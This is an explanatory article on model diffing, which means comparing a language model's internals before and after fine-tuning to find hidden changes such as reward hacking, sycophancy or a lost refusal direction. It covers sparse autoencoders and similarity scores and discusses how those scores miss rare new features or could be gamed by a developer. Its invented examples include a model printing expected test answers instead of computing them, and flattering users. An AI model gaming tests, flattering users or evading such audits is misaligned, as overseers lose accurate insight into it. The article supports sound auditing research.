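# Matching Features Across Checkpoints to Find What Fine-Tuning Changed

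## What is compared, and why features need matching

Model diffing is the comparison of two neural networks' internals to find how they differ. In AI safety, the two networks are usually the same language model before and after further training, such as training to follow instructions or write code. This training can add behaviours that nobody asked for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives two examples: reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grading, and sycophancy, where it flatters users at the expense of accuracy. Ordinary testing catches such a behaviour only when a test prompt triggers it. Model diffing is meant to reveal the behaviour without anyone having to guess that prompt.

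Model diffing is named after diff, a software tool that lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so that a programmer can review those instead of the whole. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by its changes from a model already in use. They trace the idea to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, led by Christopher Olah, a co-author of the paper. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, gave an early public account, in which an overseer uses model diffing to follow what training is doing to a model. The same post describes a game for measuring progress. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second has to find the tampering with interpretability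 tools alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. The second researcher gets only the altered network, whereas an auditor using model diffing also has the original, which should make the tampering easier to find.

Auditors hope that the difference between two checkpoints is easier to read than a whole model, mainly because it should be smaller. Fine-tuning has typically used far less computation than the original training, and Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models keep using the mechanisms they started with. If that holds generally, most of the model stays the same, and the changes are few enough that a person could look through them. This becomes less likely as developers put a larger share of their computation into fine-tuning.

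Before reporting changes, diff matches old lines to new ones by finding lines that are identical. Matching the parts of a neural network is harder because they are seldom identical after more training, and it is not even obvious what the parts are.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on what has accumulated at that one position. Leaving out some normalising steps,

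$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for that token. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, something that layer 5 writes can still be there for layer 30 to read.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each module computes. Training adjusts them, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training. Fine-tuning starts from an existing checkpoint and continues training on a narrower set of examples, or with rewards for preferred answers. The checkpoint before fine-tuning is the base model, and the one after is the fine-tuned model.

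The two checkpoints normally have the same layers of the same width, so you can subtract one set of weights from the other. The result is exact but nearly unreadable, because for a large model it consists of billions of small, unlabeled changes. Subtracting the two models' activations on the same text gets closer to what the models compute, but it still leaves thousands of numbers per token. A reader needs some way to break those numbers into meaningful parts.

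### Neurons as units

The obvious candidates are the neurons, the hidden units inside each MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that to the activation. For years researchers considered neurons poor units of analysis because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

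The leading explanation has been superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own behaviour, that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French" or "refuse this request". Three features can fit into a vector of two numbers if each has a direction 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is present with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −1/2, which a unit that turns negative values into zero removes. When two features are present with strength 1, each reads as only 1/2, so the arrangement works well only if features rarely coincide. Neither number in the vector corresponds to a single feature, so a neuron whose activation was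 either number would look polysemantic. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also look polysemantic without superposition, if a set of perfectly separate directions is rotated away from the neuron axes.

Two papers challenged this view of neurons in autumn 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron taken alone. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

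Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights in place, so each neuron keeps its position, and neuron 2,760 of layer 28 can be compared across checkpoints without any matching. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

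Even if neurons are clean, there may be too many to read. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Diffs more often use learned units, which should give a shorter description of each token but have no stable numbering.

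### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Its encoder works out which directions to use and how strongly, and its decoder adds them up:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

$h$ is the activation, $U$ and $b$ are the encoder's weights and offsets, and $\sigma$ in the simplest version sets negative entries to zero. The code $z$ usually has several times as many entries as $h$, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Column $d_i$ of the matrix $D$ is a decoder direction, the vector that unit $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ when it is active, and $c$ is a constant offset. Together, the directions form the dictionary. On the word "bonjour", an SAE might return 4.1 times direction 88 plus 1.7 times direction 902. A researcher would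 then read other texts where direction 88 is active to work out what it stands for.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|\,\Big].$$

The first term penalises error in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the code, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Designers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise training could halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, which limits the number of active units directly.

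A latent is one learned unit of a dictionary trained on a model, and it may capture one of the model's features well, badly or in part. Researchers choose the number of latents before training, so it doesn't show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are live. Several latents can also duplicate one another. Good scores on the usual evaluations don't prove much either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. Barez and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which something is a feature only if its activity predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on it.

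### Why the numbering means nothing

Suppose an auditor trains one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, at the same layer, and compares latent 1 with latent 1, latent 2 with latent 2 and so on. This fails even when the two models are the same. Take any dictionary and shuffle its latents with a permutation matrix $P$, reordering the rows of $U$, the entries of $b$ and the columns of $D$ together. Then

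$$(DP^{\top})\,\sigma(PUh + Pb) + c = DP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Uh+b) + c = D\,\sigma(Uh+b) + c,$$

because $\sigma$ treats every entry alike. The reconstruction is the same and so is the penalty. A dictionary of $n$ latents therefore has $n!$ orderings with exactly equal loss, and the accidents of the random start decide which one comes out. With three latents, one run might number French, computer code and sarcasm as 1, 2 and 3, and the next run as 3, 1 and 2. A comparison by number would report three changes where there were none.

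Sorting would fix this if both dictionaries held the same latents in a different order, but often they don't. To describe the problem, Barez and colleagues suppose that activations come from a true dictionary, $h = D^{*}z^{*} + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. According to classical theory, training can recover $D^{*}$, up to order and scale, when its directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, as they probably do in large language models, several different sparse sums can give the same activation, and reconstruction error alone is not enough to identify the true one. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their latents. One dictionary may also have several narrow latents where the other has a single broad one, which is called feature splitting.

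The model's own directions may also have moved between checkpoints. A matching method has two main kinds of evidence about a latent. These are its decoder direction and its activation profile, which records how strongly the latent is active on each token of a fixed set of texts. The two can conflict in ways that depend on what fine-tuning did.

### Five ways a feature can differ

Fine-tuning can change when a feature is active, which direction represents it, and how later layers use that direction. The examples here are invented.

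- A new direction appears. A company fine-tunes a model on the manuals of its Zelphine pump. Afterwards a direction that the base model never used is active at every mention of the pump.
- An old direction rotates. In both models a feature is active on French text and makes French continuations likelier. In the fine-tuned model its direction lies 50 degrees from where it was.
- An old direction becomes active on different inputs. In the base model it was active on flattery between characters in novels. Now it is also active whenever users submit their own work for comment.
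- An old direction has a different effect on the output. In both models it is active when a prompt mentions that automatic tests will check some code. In the fine-tuned model alone, it leads to programs that print the expected answers without computing them.
- An old direction disappears. In the base model it was active on requests for dangerous instructions and led to a refusal. After fine-tuning, no text activates it.

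Real changes can mix these cases, and a method can misclassify them. Pairing latents by direction tends to register a large rotation as one feature disappearing and another appearing, and Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from features that it merely moved. A rotation may also reflect a change in how the model uses a feature. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary learned on two models together, on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found some shared latents whose two decoder directions hardly agreed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate in depth. A later toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of research notes, reproduced such disagreement by rotating features that both models shared. Real rotations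 can therefore cause the disagreement, but this does not settle whether a rotated feature also has a new function.

A change in a feature's effect can be even harder to find. If the feature's direction and activation profile are unchanged, the difference lies entirely in the weights of later layers, and matching features at the layer under study will not reveal it. An auditor would have to add the direction to both models' activations, or remove it, and compare the effects on their outputs.

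### From changed features to changed goals

A model's goal has changed, in the sense that worries auditors, if its outputs now tend towards a different outcome across many situations, even when reaching that outcome takes different steps. The pump direction reflects new knowledge, and the rotated French direction reflects only a change in how the model represents French. The flattery direction could reflect a changed goal. If it led the model to praise weak essays, business plans and code, the model could fairly be said to have a new aim of winning approval, but not if it only made comments on essays more polite. The direction for automatic tests could also reflect a new goal if its effects were similarly broad. Losing the refusal direction would be dangerous, but would not necessarily mean the model had gained a new goal.

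The kind of change therefore tells us little, and a list of changed features does not by itself show what a model's goals are. One reason is that a model can have a feature without using it. Barez and colleagues imagine a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model might not use this feature, and the original might still have some representation that could steer it towards confessing. They advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

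Quite different models can also produce the same list. Suppose the latents that grew stronger represent pleased users, graded tests and reviewers' comments. That list could come from a model that had learned to pursue approval or from one fine-tuned on a harmless archive of product reviews. To tell them apart, an auditor could remove those latents' directions from the fine-tuned model's activations, show the model bad work, and check whether it still praises the work.

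## Finding which layers changed with whole-layer similarity scores

Training good dictionaries for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so auditors can start with a method that takes less. They run both checkpoints on the same texts, record the activations at each layer, and compute a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are. They then examine the layers with low scores more closely.

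### Four ways to score a layer

The simplest score is the mean cosine similarity. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the base and fine-tuned models' activations on token $i$, then over $n$ tokens it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

A value of 1 means every pair of vectors points the same way, and 0 means the pairs are at right angles on average. The comparison works only if both models use the same coordinate system. Two checkpoints roughly share one because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but the cosine would be meaningless for models trained from different random starts, which don't share one.

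Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for that harder case. It compares how each model arranges the same tokens relative to one another. Stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. The table $XX^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of tokens in the base model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each read as one long vector:

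$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

An older score, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before, and averages the correlations. Procrustes distance finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set of centred activations closest to the other, and measures the remaining distance, $\min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F$.

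The scores respond to different things:

| What fine-tuning does to a layer | Mean cosine | CKA | CCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to every activation | changes | no change | no change | no change |
| Doubles every activation | no change | no change | no change | changes, unless normalised |
| Rotates all activations together | changes | no change | no change | no change |
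| Stretches some directions more than others | changes | changes | no change | changes |

CCA scores stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives the same result for all data once the activations have at least as many entries as there are samples, so CCA can't distinguish one layer's activations from another's in that case.

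Ignoring rotation makes sense for separately trained models, whose axes are arbitrary, but a rotation between two checkpoints is a real change because later layers read particular directions. If a layer's activations rotated, those later layers would compute something different unless their weights changed to match. Yet a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1 however low the cosine fell, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out. The same can happen when a single feature rotates, like the French feature from the previous section, whose direction moved by 50 degrees. If its old and new directions are both at right angles to everything else in the layer, every dot product between tokens stays the same, so CKA is exactly 1 even though the cosine falls on French text.

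CKA also misses a constant shift, because it subtracts the mean, yet adding one fixed vector to a model's activations can be enough to change its behaviour. Cosine responds to such a shift, but a large component shared by all activations can keep it high even when the rest changes. Suppose every activation has a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a token-specific part of length 3. Fine-tuning could replace every token-specific part with an unrelated one at right angles to both, and the cosine would still be 100/109, or about 0.92. Subtracting the mean first avoids this, but then cosine misses the constant shift too.

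Neither CKA nor cosine similarity changes when every activation doubles. Missing this change probably matters less, since transformer modules normalise their input, but the doubling would still halve each later layer's contribution relative to the total.

### The last layers usually change most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' mean activations, which CKA leaves out, stayed below 1 for most layers and rose above 12 over the last five. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the largest changes in about the last tenth of the layers,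 for all four models and every task it covers.

Some of the drop in similarity in late layers may reflect the output's format more than its content. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. One version outputs movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. The cosine similarity between their mean activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, and most of the change was in the final third of the model. Versions with the same output format but different training tasks differed much less in the late layers. Fine-tuning a language model to answer in a chat format could plausibly have a similar effect. If so, a drop in late-layer similarity would be weak evidence of anything an auditor is looking for.

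A low score at a late layer also does not mean that the change began there, since a change introduced at layer 10 can persist to layer 30. The layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the new behaviour.

### A rare new feature barely moves the score

Suppose the base model's activations at some layer vary along 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. The fine-tuned model keeps all of them and adds one new direction, uncorrelated with the rest, with variance $r$. Dividing by the number of tokens, $X^\top X$ has 100 ones on its diagonal and a zero for the new direction, $Y^\top Y$ has $r$ in place of the zero, and $Y^\top X$ is the same as $X^\top X$. Then

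$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100 + r^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/100}}.$$

If the new direction has the same variance as each of the existing ones, $r = 1$ and CKA drops by only half a percent, from 1 to about 0.995.

A hidden behaviour is likely to be much rarer. If the new direction has size 1 when active and is active on 1% of inputs, its variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, and CKA is about 0.9999995. The drop in CKA is roughly $r^2/200$, so dividing a feature's variance by 100 divides the drop by 10,000. If the trigger never appears in the auditor's texts, the score doesn't change at all.

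Other scores are better than CKA at detecting this change, but still not good enough. A normalised Procrustes similarity depends on $r$ instead of $r^2$, and gives about 0.99995. The mean cosine is also about 0.99995, since it is 1 on the 99% of tokens where nothing changed and about 0.995 on the rest. Both drops are about a hundred times larger than CKA's, but ordinary fine-tuning moves these scores much further.

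Real activations behave similarly. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data until its similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. With CKA, the artificial data could score that highly and still lack information about the monkeys' task that the recordings contained. They traced this to CKA's heavy weighting of high-variance directions. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), language representations reduced to their 300 highest-variance directions still had a CKA of 0.993 with the originals.

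The discarded directions can matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the lowest-variance directions from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well a simple classifier could predict a text's sentiment from the rest. CKA tracked the classifier's accuracy much less closely than Procrustes distance did.

### When SAE codes change more than activations

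Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argued that high similarity between activations hides large changes underneath, and used SAEs to look for them. The starting model was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, then ran each copy and the original on held-out examples of its task. SAEs trained on the original model encoded both sets of activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. The mean cosines at layer 22 after fine-tuning, using the largest SAE, were:

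| Task | Activations | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra takes the gap to mean that the activations look stable but have changed substantially in meaning. This may be partly right, but the numbers don't establish it.

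A cosine of 0.96 does not indicate that activations are very stable. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length. The SAE also subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so a component shared by all activations can raise the cosine between activations without raising the cosine between their codes.

The SAE's thresholds could account for much of the remaining gap. In these SAEs, a latent is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold. Otherwise, its entry in the code is zero. Suppose two latents have thresholds of 1. Before fine-tuning, their inputs are 1.02 and 0.98, so the code is (1.02, 0). Afterwards, the inputs are 0.98 and 1.02, so the code is (0, 1.02). The cosine between the inputs is 0.999, but the cosine between the codes is 0, even though the model may not have changed in any important way.

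A simple control would be to add random vectors to the original model's activations, each as long as the shift that fine-tuning caused on that token, and encode the result. If the code cosine also fell to around 0.56, the drop would be a property of the SAE. Chopra doesn't report this control. The study does push activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them and count how many latents switch on or off, but it compares those directions with one another, not with random ones.

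Fine-tuning on tool calling moved the activations slightly more than fine-tuning on refusals did, but it moved the codes far less. This is some evidence that magnification doesn't fully explain the changes in the codes, which must depend on more than the size of the shift in activations. However, the difference could come from the texts, since each model processed texts from its own task.

Chopra's claim that safety training mostly affects earlier layers looks weaker. It rests on 30 latents switching at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, the reverse of the usual pattern. The study got these counts by taking the ten most affected latents for each unusually disruptive direction, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By both cosines, refusal training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

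### Too few samples

CKA can also make unrelated activations look almost identical. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each and found a CKA of 0.976 between them. Random vectors with that many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so the largest entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are on the diagonal, which holds each sample's dot product with itself. Two matrices that are both nearly diagonal have a high cosine similarity whatever the data.

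Researchers had known of this bias for years. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of unrelated random data. With $n$ samples and $d$ entries in both sets, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1},$$

which for Tang and colleagues' case is 8,192/8,393, or 0.976. Ordinary CKA can even rise when the data gets worse: in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), it went up after researchers added noise to one set of representations or shuffled the samples.

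A debiased version sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the remaining terms, which brought Tang and colleagues' score down to 0.001. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, so some bias always remains. They recommend no single score for every purpose, but they show that the squared distance between the two centred tables, unlike the cosine between them, can be estimated without bias.

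Auditors of language models can mostly avoid this inflation by using more text. With activations of 4,096 entries, the formula gives 0.80 for 1,000 samples and 0.04 for 100,000. The risk is greatest when researchers average each text's activations into a single vector, as Zhao and colleagues did for CKA with 1,000 texts per dataset. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than random ones, so the inflation in their results was probably well below 0.80. The late shift in mean activations doesn't depend on CKA. To measure how much similarity is unrelated to the inputs, Murphy and colleagues recommend a shuffled control, which pairs each activation from one model with the other model's activation for a different sample.

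Even with debiased scores, an auditor still has to work out what counts as low. Tang and colleagues found debiased CKAs of 0.61 to 0.80 between language models from seven unrelated releases. In another test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against an unrelated model and 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

### Low scores without a change in function

CKA can also overstate a change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took an image classifier's internal representations of 10,000 pictures and moved some of them in a direction that left the classes as easy to separate as before. CKA between the original and altered sets fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. Moving one picture's representation far enough also made CKA collapse. If one outlier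 can produce a low CKA, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* goes too far in calling a low score "definitive evidence" that the relations between samples have fundamentally changed.

Davari and colleagues then trained the network so that the CKA scores between its own layers formed patterns they had chosen, including a picture of a Christmas tree. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%. They did not try to hide the difference between two checkpoints, but a developer could presumably train a model to do that in the same way. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should give a high CKA score little weight.

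### Choosing layers to examine

A clear drop in several similarity scores at a layer, measured on enough text and with a shuffled control, is a good reason to train dictionaries there. Using more than one score helps because they fail in different ways, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found that none was consistently best at tracking changes in function. Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures and datasets, so comparing layers within the same pair of models is safer than using a fixed cutoff.

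A layer with a score near 1 can still contain a new feature that is active on 1% of inputs. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour cares about that kind of feature, so a high score isn't a reason to skip the layer. Reading the individual tokens with the lowest cosines may reveal a change that is hard to see in the average. In the example with 100 directions, the affected tokens would be easy to spot because their cosines would be about 0.995 and all the others would be 1. In Chopra's models, the average at layer 22 was between 0.96 and 0.98, so a dip that small would probably go unnoticed. Finding it would require a way to separate the new feature from everything else that changed.

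## Following one set of features from the base model into the fine-tuned model

A single score per layer can't isolate a rare new feature, so an auditor has to compare smaller units. The easiest to compare are units that keep the same index through fine-tuning, because the auditor doesn't have to search for each unit's counterpart. These include the model's neurons and the latents of an SAE trained on the base model, whether researchers leave that SAE unchanged or continue training it on the fine-tuned model.

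### Neurons

On a given token, neuron $i$ contributes $a_i w_i$, its activation times its output vector. If fine-tuning changes these to $a'_i$ and $w'_i$, the neuron's contribution changes by

$$a'_i w'_i - a_i w_i = (a'_i - a_i)\,w_i + a'_i\,(w'_i - w_i).$$

The first term is the effect of the change in the neuron's activation, and the second is the effect of the change in its output vector. Both are exact, and computing them requires no extra training. A large first term doesn't mean that the neuron's own weights changed, since its input from lower layers may have changed.

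Neurons with the same number in the base and fine-tuned models have a common history, but they don't necessarily do the same thing. Fine-tuning could in principle turn a neuron for French into one for pumps. Comparing the models would show a large change in that neuron, but someone would still have to work out what it now does. The papers of autumn 2026 matter to model diffing because they suggest that people can often work this out.

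Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He bases it partly on InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to the architecture, because 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in a version with ordinary later improvements and the same size and training data. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) adds that he traces the neuron for cats and cars to a V shape common to both. Among the sceptics it cites, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

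Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence for Cammarata's view. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP neurons on each token. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured what share of neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the same rise in loss. The share was 37.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% for the largest, so the first result doesn't apply to all models. Average loss is also a poor guide for an auditor, because zeroing the weaker neurons could remove a behaviour that appears on one prompt in ten thousand while barely changing the average.

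For model diffing, it is enough that the neurons that changed most are few and readable, as they seem to be in some models. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also studied "unlearning", fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the work, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the most probable again.

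The list of changed neurons will be less useful when fine-tuning spreads a change thinly over thousands of them. It can also be misleading when the change began in an attention module, since neurons in later layers will only show its effects.

### A frozen dictionary

Another option is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and run it on both models' activations for the same text. Latent 500 then has the same encoder weights and decoder direction for both models, so only its activation can differ. This works well for a feature that has become active on different inputs, like the flattery feature in the first section, or one that no text activates any more. It works much less well for new or rotated directions.

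Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction $n$ of length one, active with strength $r$ at every mention of the Zelphine pump. If the closest decoder direction has cosine $c$ with $n$, that latent alone can at best reproduce a piece of length $rc$, which leaves a squared error of

$$r^2(1-c^2).$$

With $c = 0.4$, 84% of the new direction's squared length is missing. The auditor would see an old latent for industrial machinery become somewhat more active, but would see nothing about Zelphine. A sum of many latents could in principle reproduce $n$ exactly, because a dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. But a sparse code allows only a limited number of active latents per token, and most of those are needed to represent the rest of the activation.

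The missing part ends up in the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$, where an auditor can look for it. The auditor computes this error for both models, lists the tokens on which it grew most, and checks whether the extra error points in the same direction each time. If it does, and the tokens all involve the pump, averaging the extra error gives a rough estimate of $n$. A larger error doesn't prove the model has a new direction, though, because an SAE also reconstructs old features less well when they occur in unfamiliar combinations.

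In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used frozen dictionaries to argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of teaching the model new ones. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text, at three depths in each of six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then applied these SAEs to the chat versions of the same models.

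Switching from web text to chat text while still running the base model raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did better than the transferred ones, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. Those SAEs had also trained on chat text, so their advantage may have little to do with new directions in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues did not train an SAE on the base model's activations for chat text, which would have separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

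They next looked at the web-text tokens on which the two models disagreed most, with a cosine below 0.9 between their activations. These were about 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

averaging the top and the bottom over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. They take a value below 1 as evidence that the old dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model. It does show that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. But the error that remains is still 30–70% as large as the entire shift caused by fine-tuning, which leaves plenty of room for directions that the dictionary lacks.

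The active latents also differed a lot. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active per token, the models shared roughly 18 to 67. Some of this difference may come from latents near the cut-off moving in and out of the active set, the same problem as with the SAE codes in Chopra's study.

### The refusal case

*Feature Drift* includes a test on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues calculated this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then ranked the frozen SAE's latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions, once for the chat model and once for the base model, and tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted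 sum of the top-ranked latents' decoder directions.

The direction rebuilt from 64 latents chosen using the chat model's activity had a cosine of 0.51 with the real one. The direction rebuilt from 64 latents chosen using the base model's activity had a cosine of 0.34, and the two sets shared only five latents. Removing the first rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the real direction did. Adding it on harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. Removing the second left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it almost never caused a refusal.

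This is good evidence that latents available before fine-tuning can be enough to control refusal afterwards, but weaker evidence that refusal contains nothing new. A cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unaccounted for, and some of that could be a direction the base model never used. Having many latents to choose from doesn't explain the fit, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.17. The base and chat models are also harder to compare because the chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, while the base model received it in a plainer format.

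The broader claim that fine-tuning recombines existing features is partly an assumption of the method. A frozen dictionary represents every change in activations as a change in old latents plus an error, so the analysis will always find old latents whose activity changed. To test whether fine-tuning also creates new directions, researchers have to explain the error or train the dictionary further on the fine-tuned model.

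### Several checkpoints instead of two

Researchers can also use a frozen dictionary to follow latents through a series of checkpoints. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, did this to study why teaching a model new facts makes it worse at recalling old ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question-answering data in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were unknown to the model, and varied the length of training. They used public SAEs to encode the activations at each model's middle layer.

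MoRFI keeps a latent only if its average activation rises or falls steadily as the share of unknown facts increases. The procedure resamples the test questions 1,000 times, applies two trend tests each time, and ranks the latents that pass by their total change. A latent must rank in the top 1,000 in every resample. Between 160 and 713 latents per model met these criteria for each direction of change.

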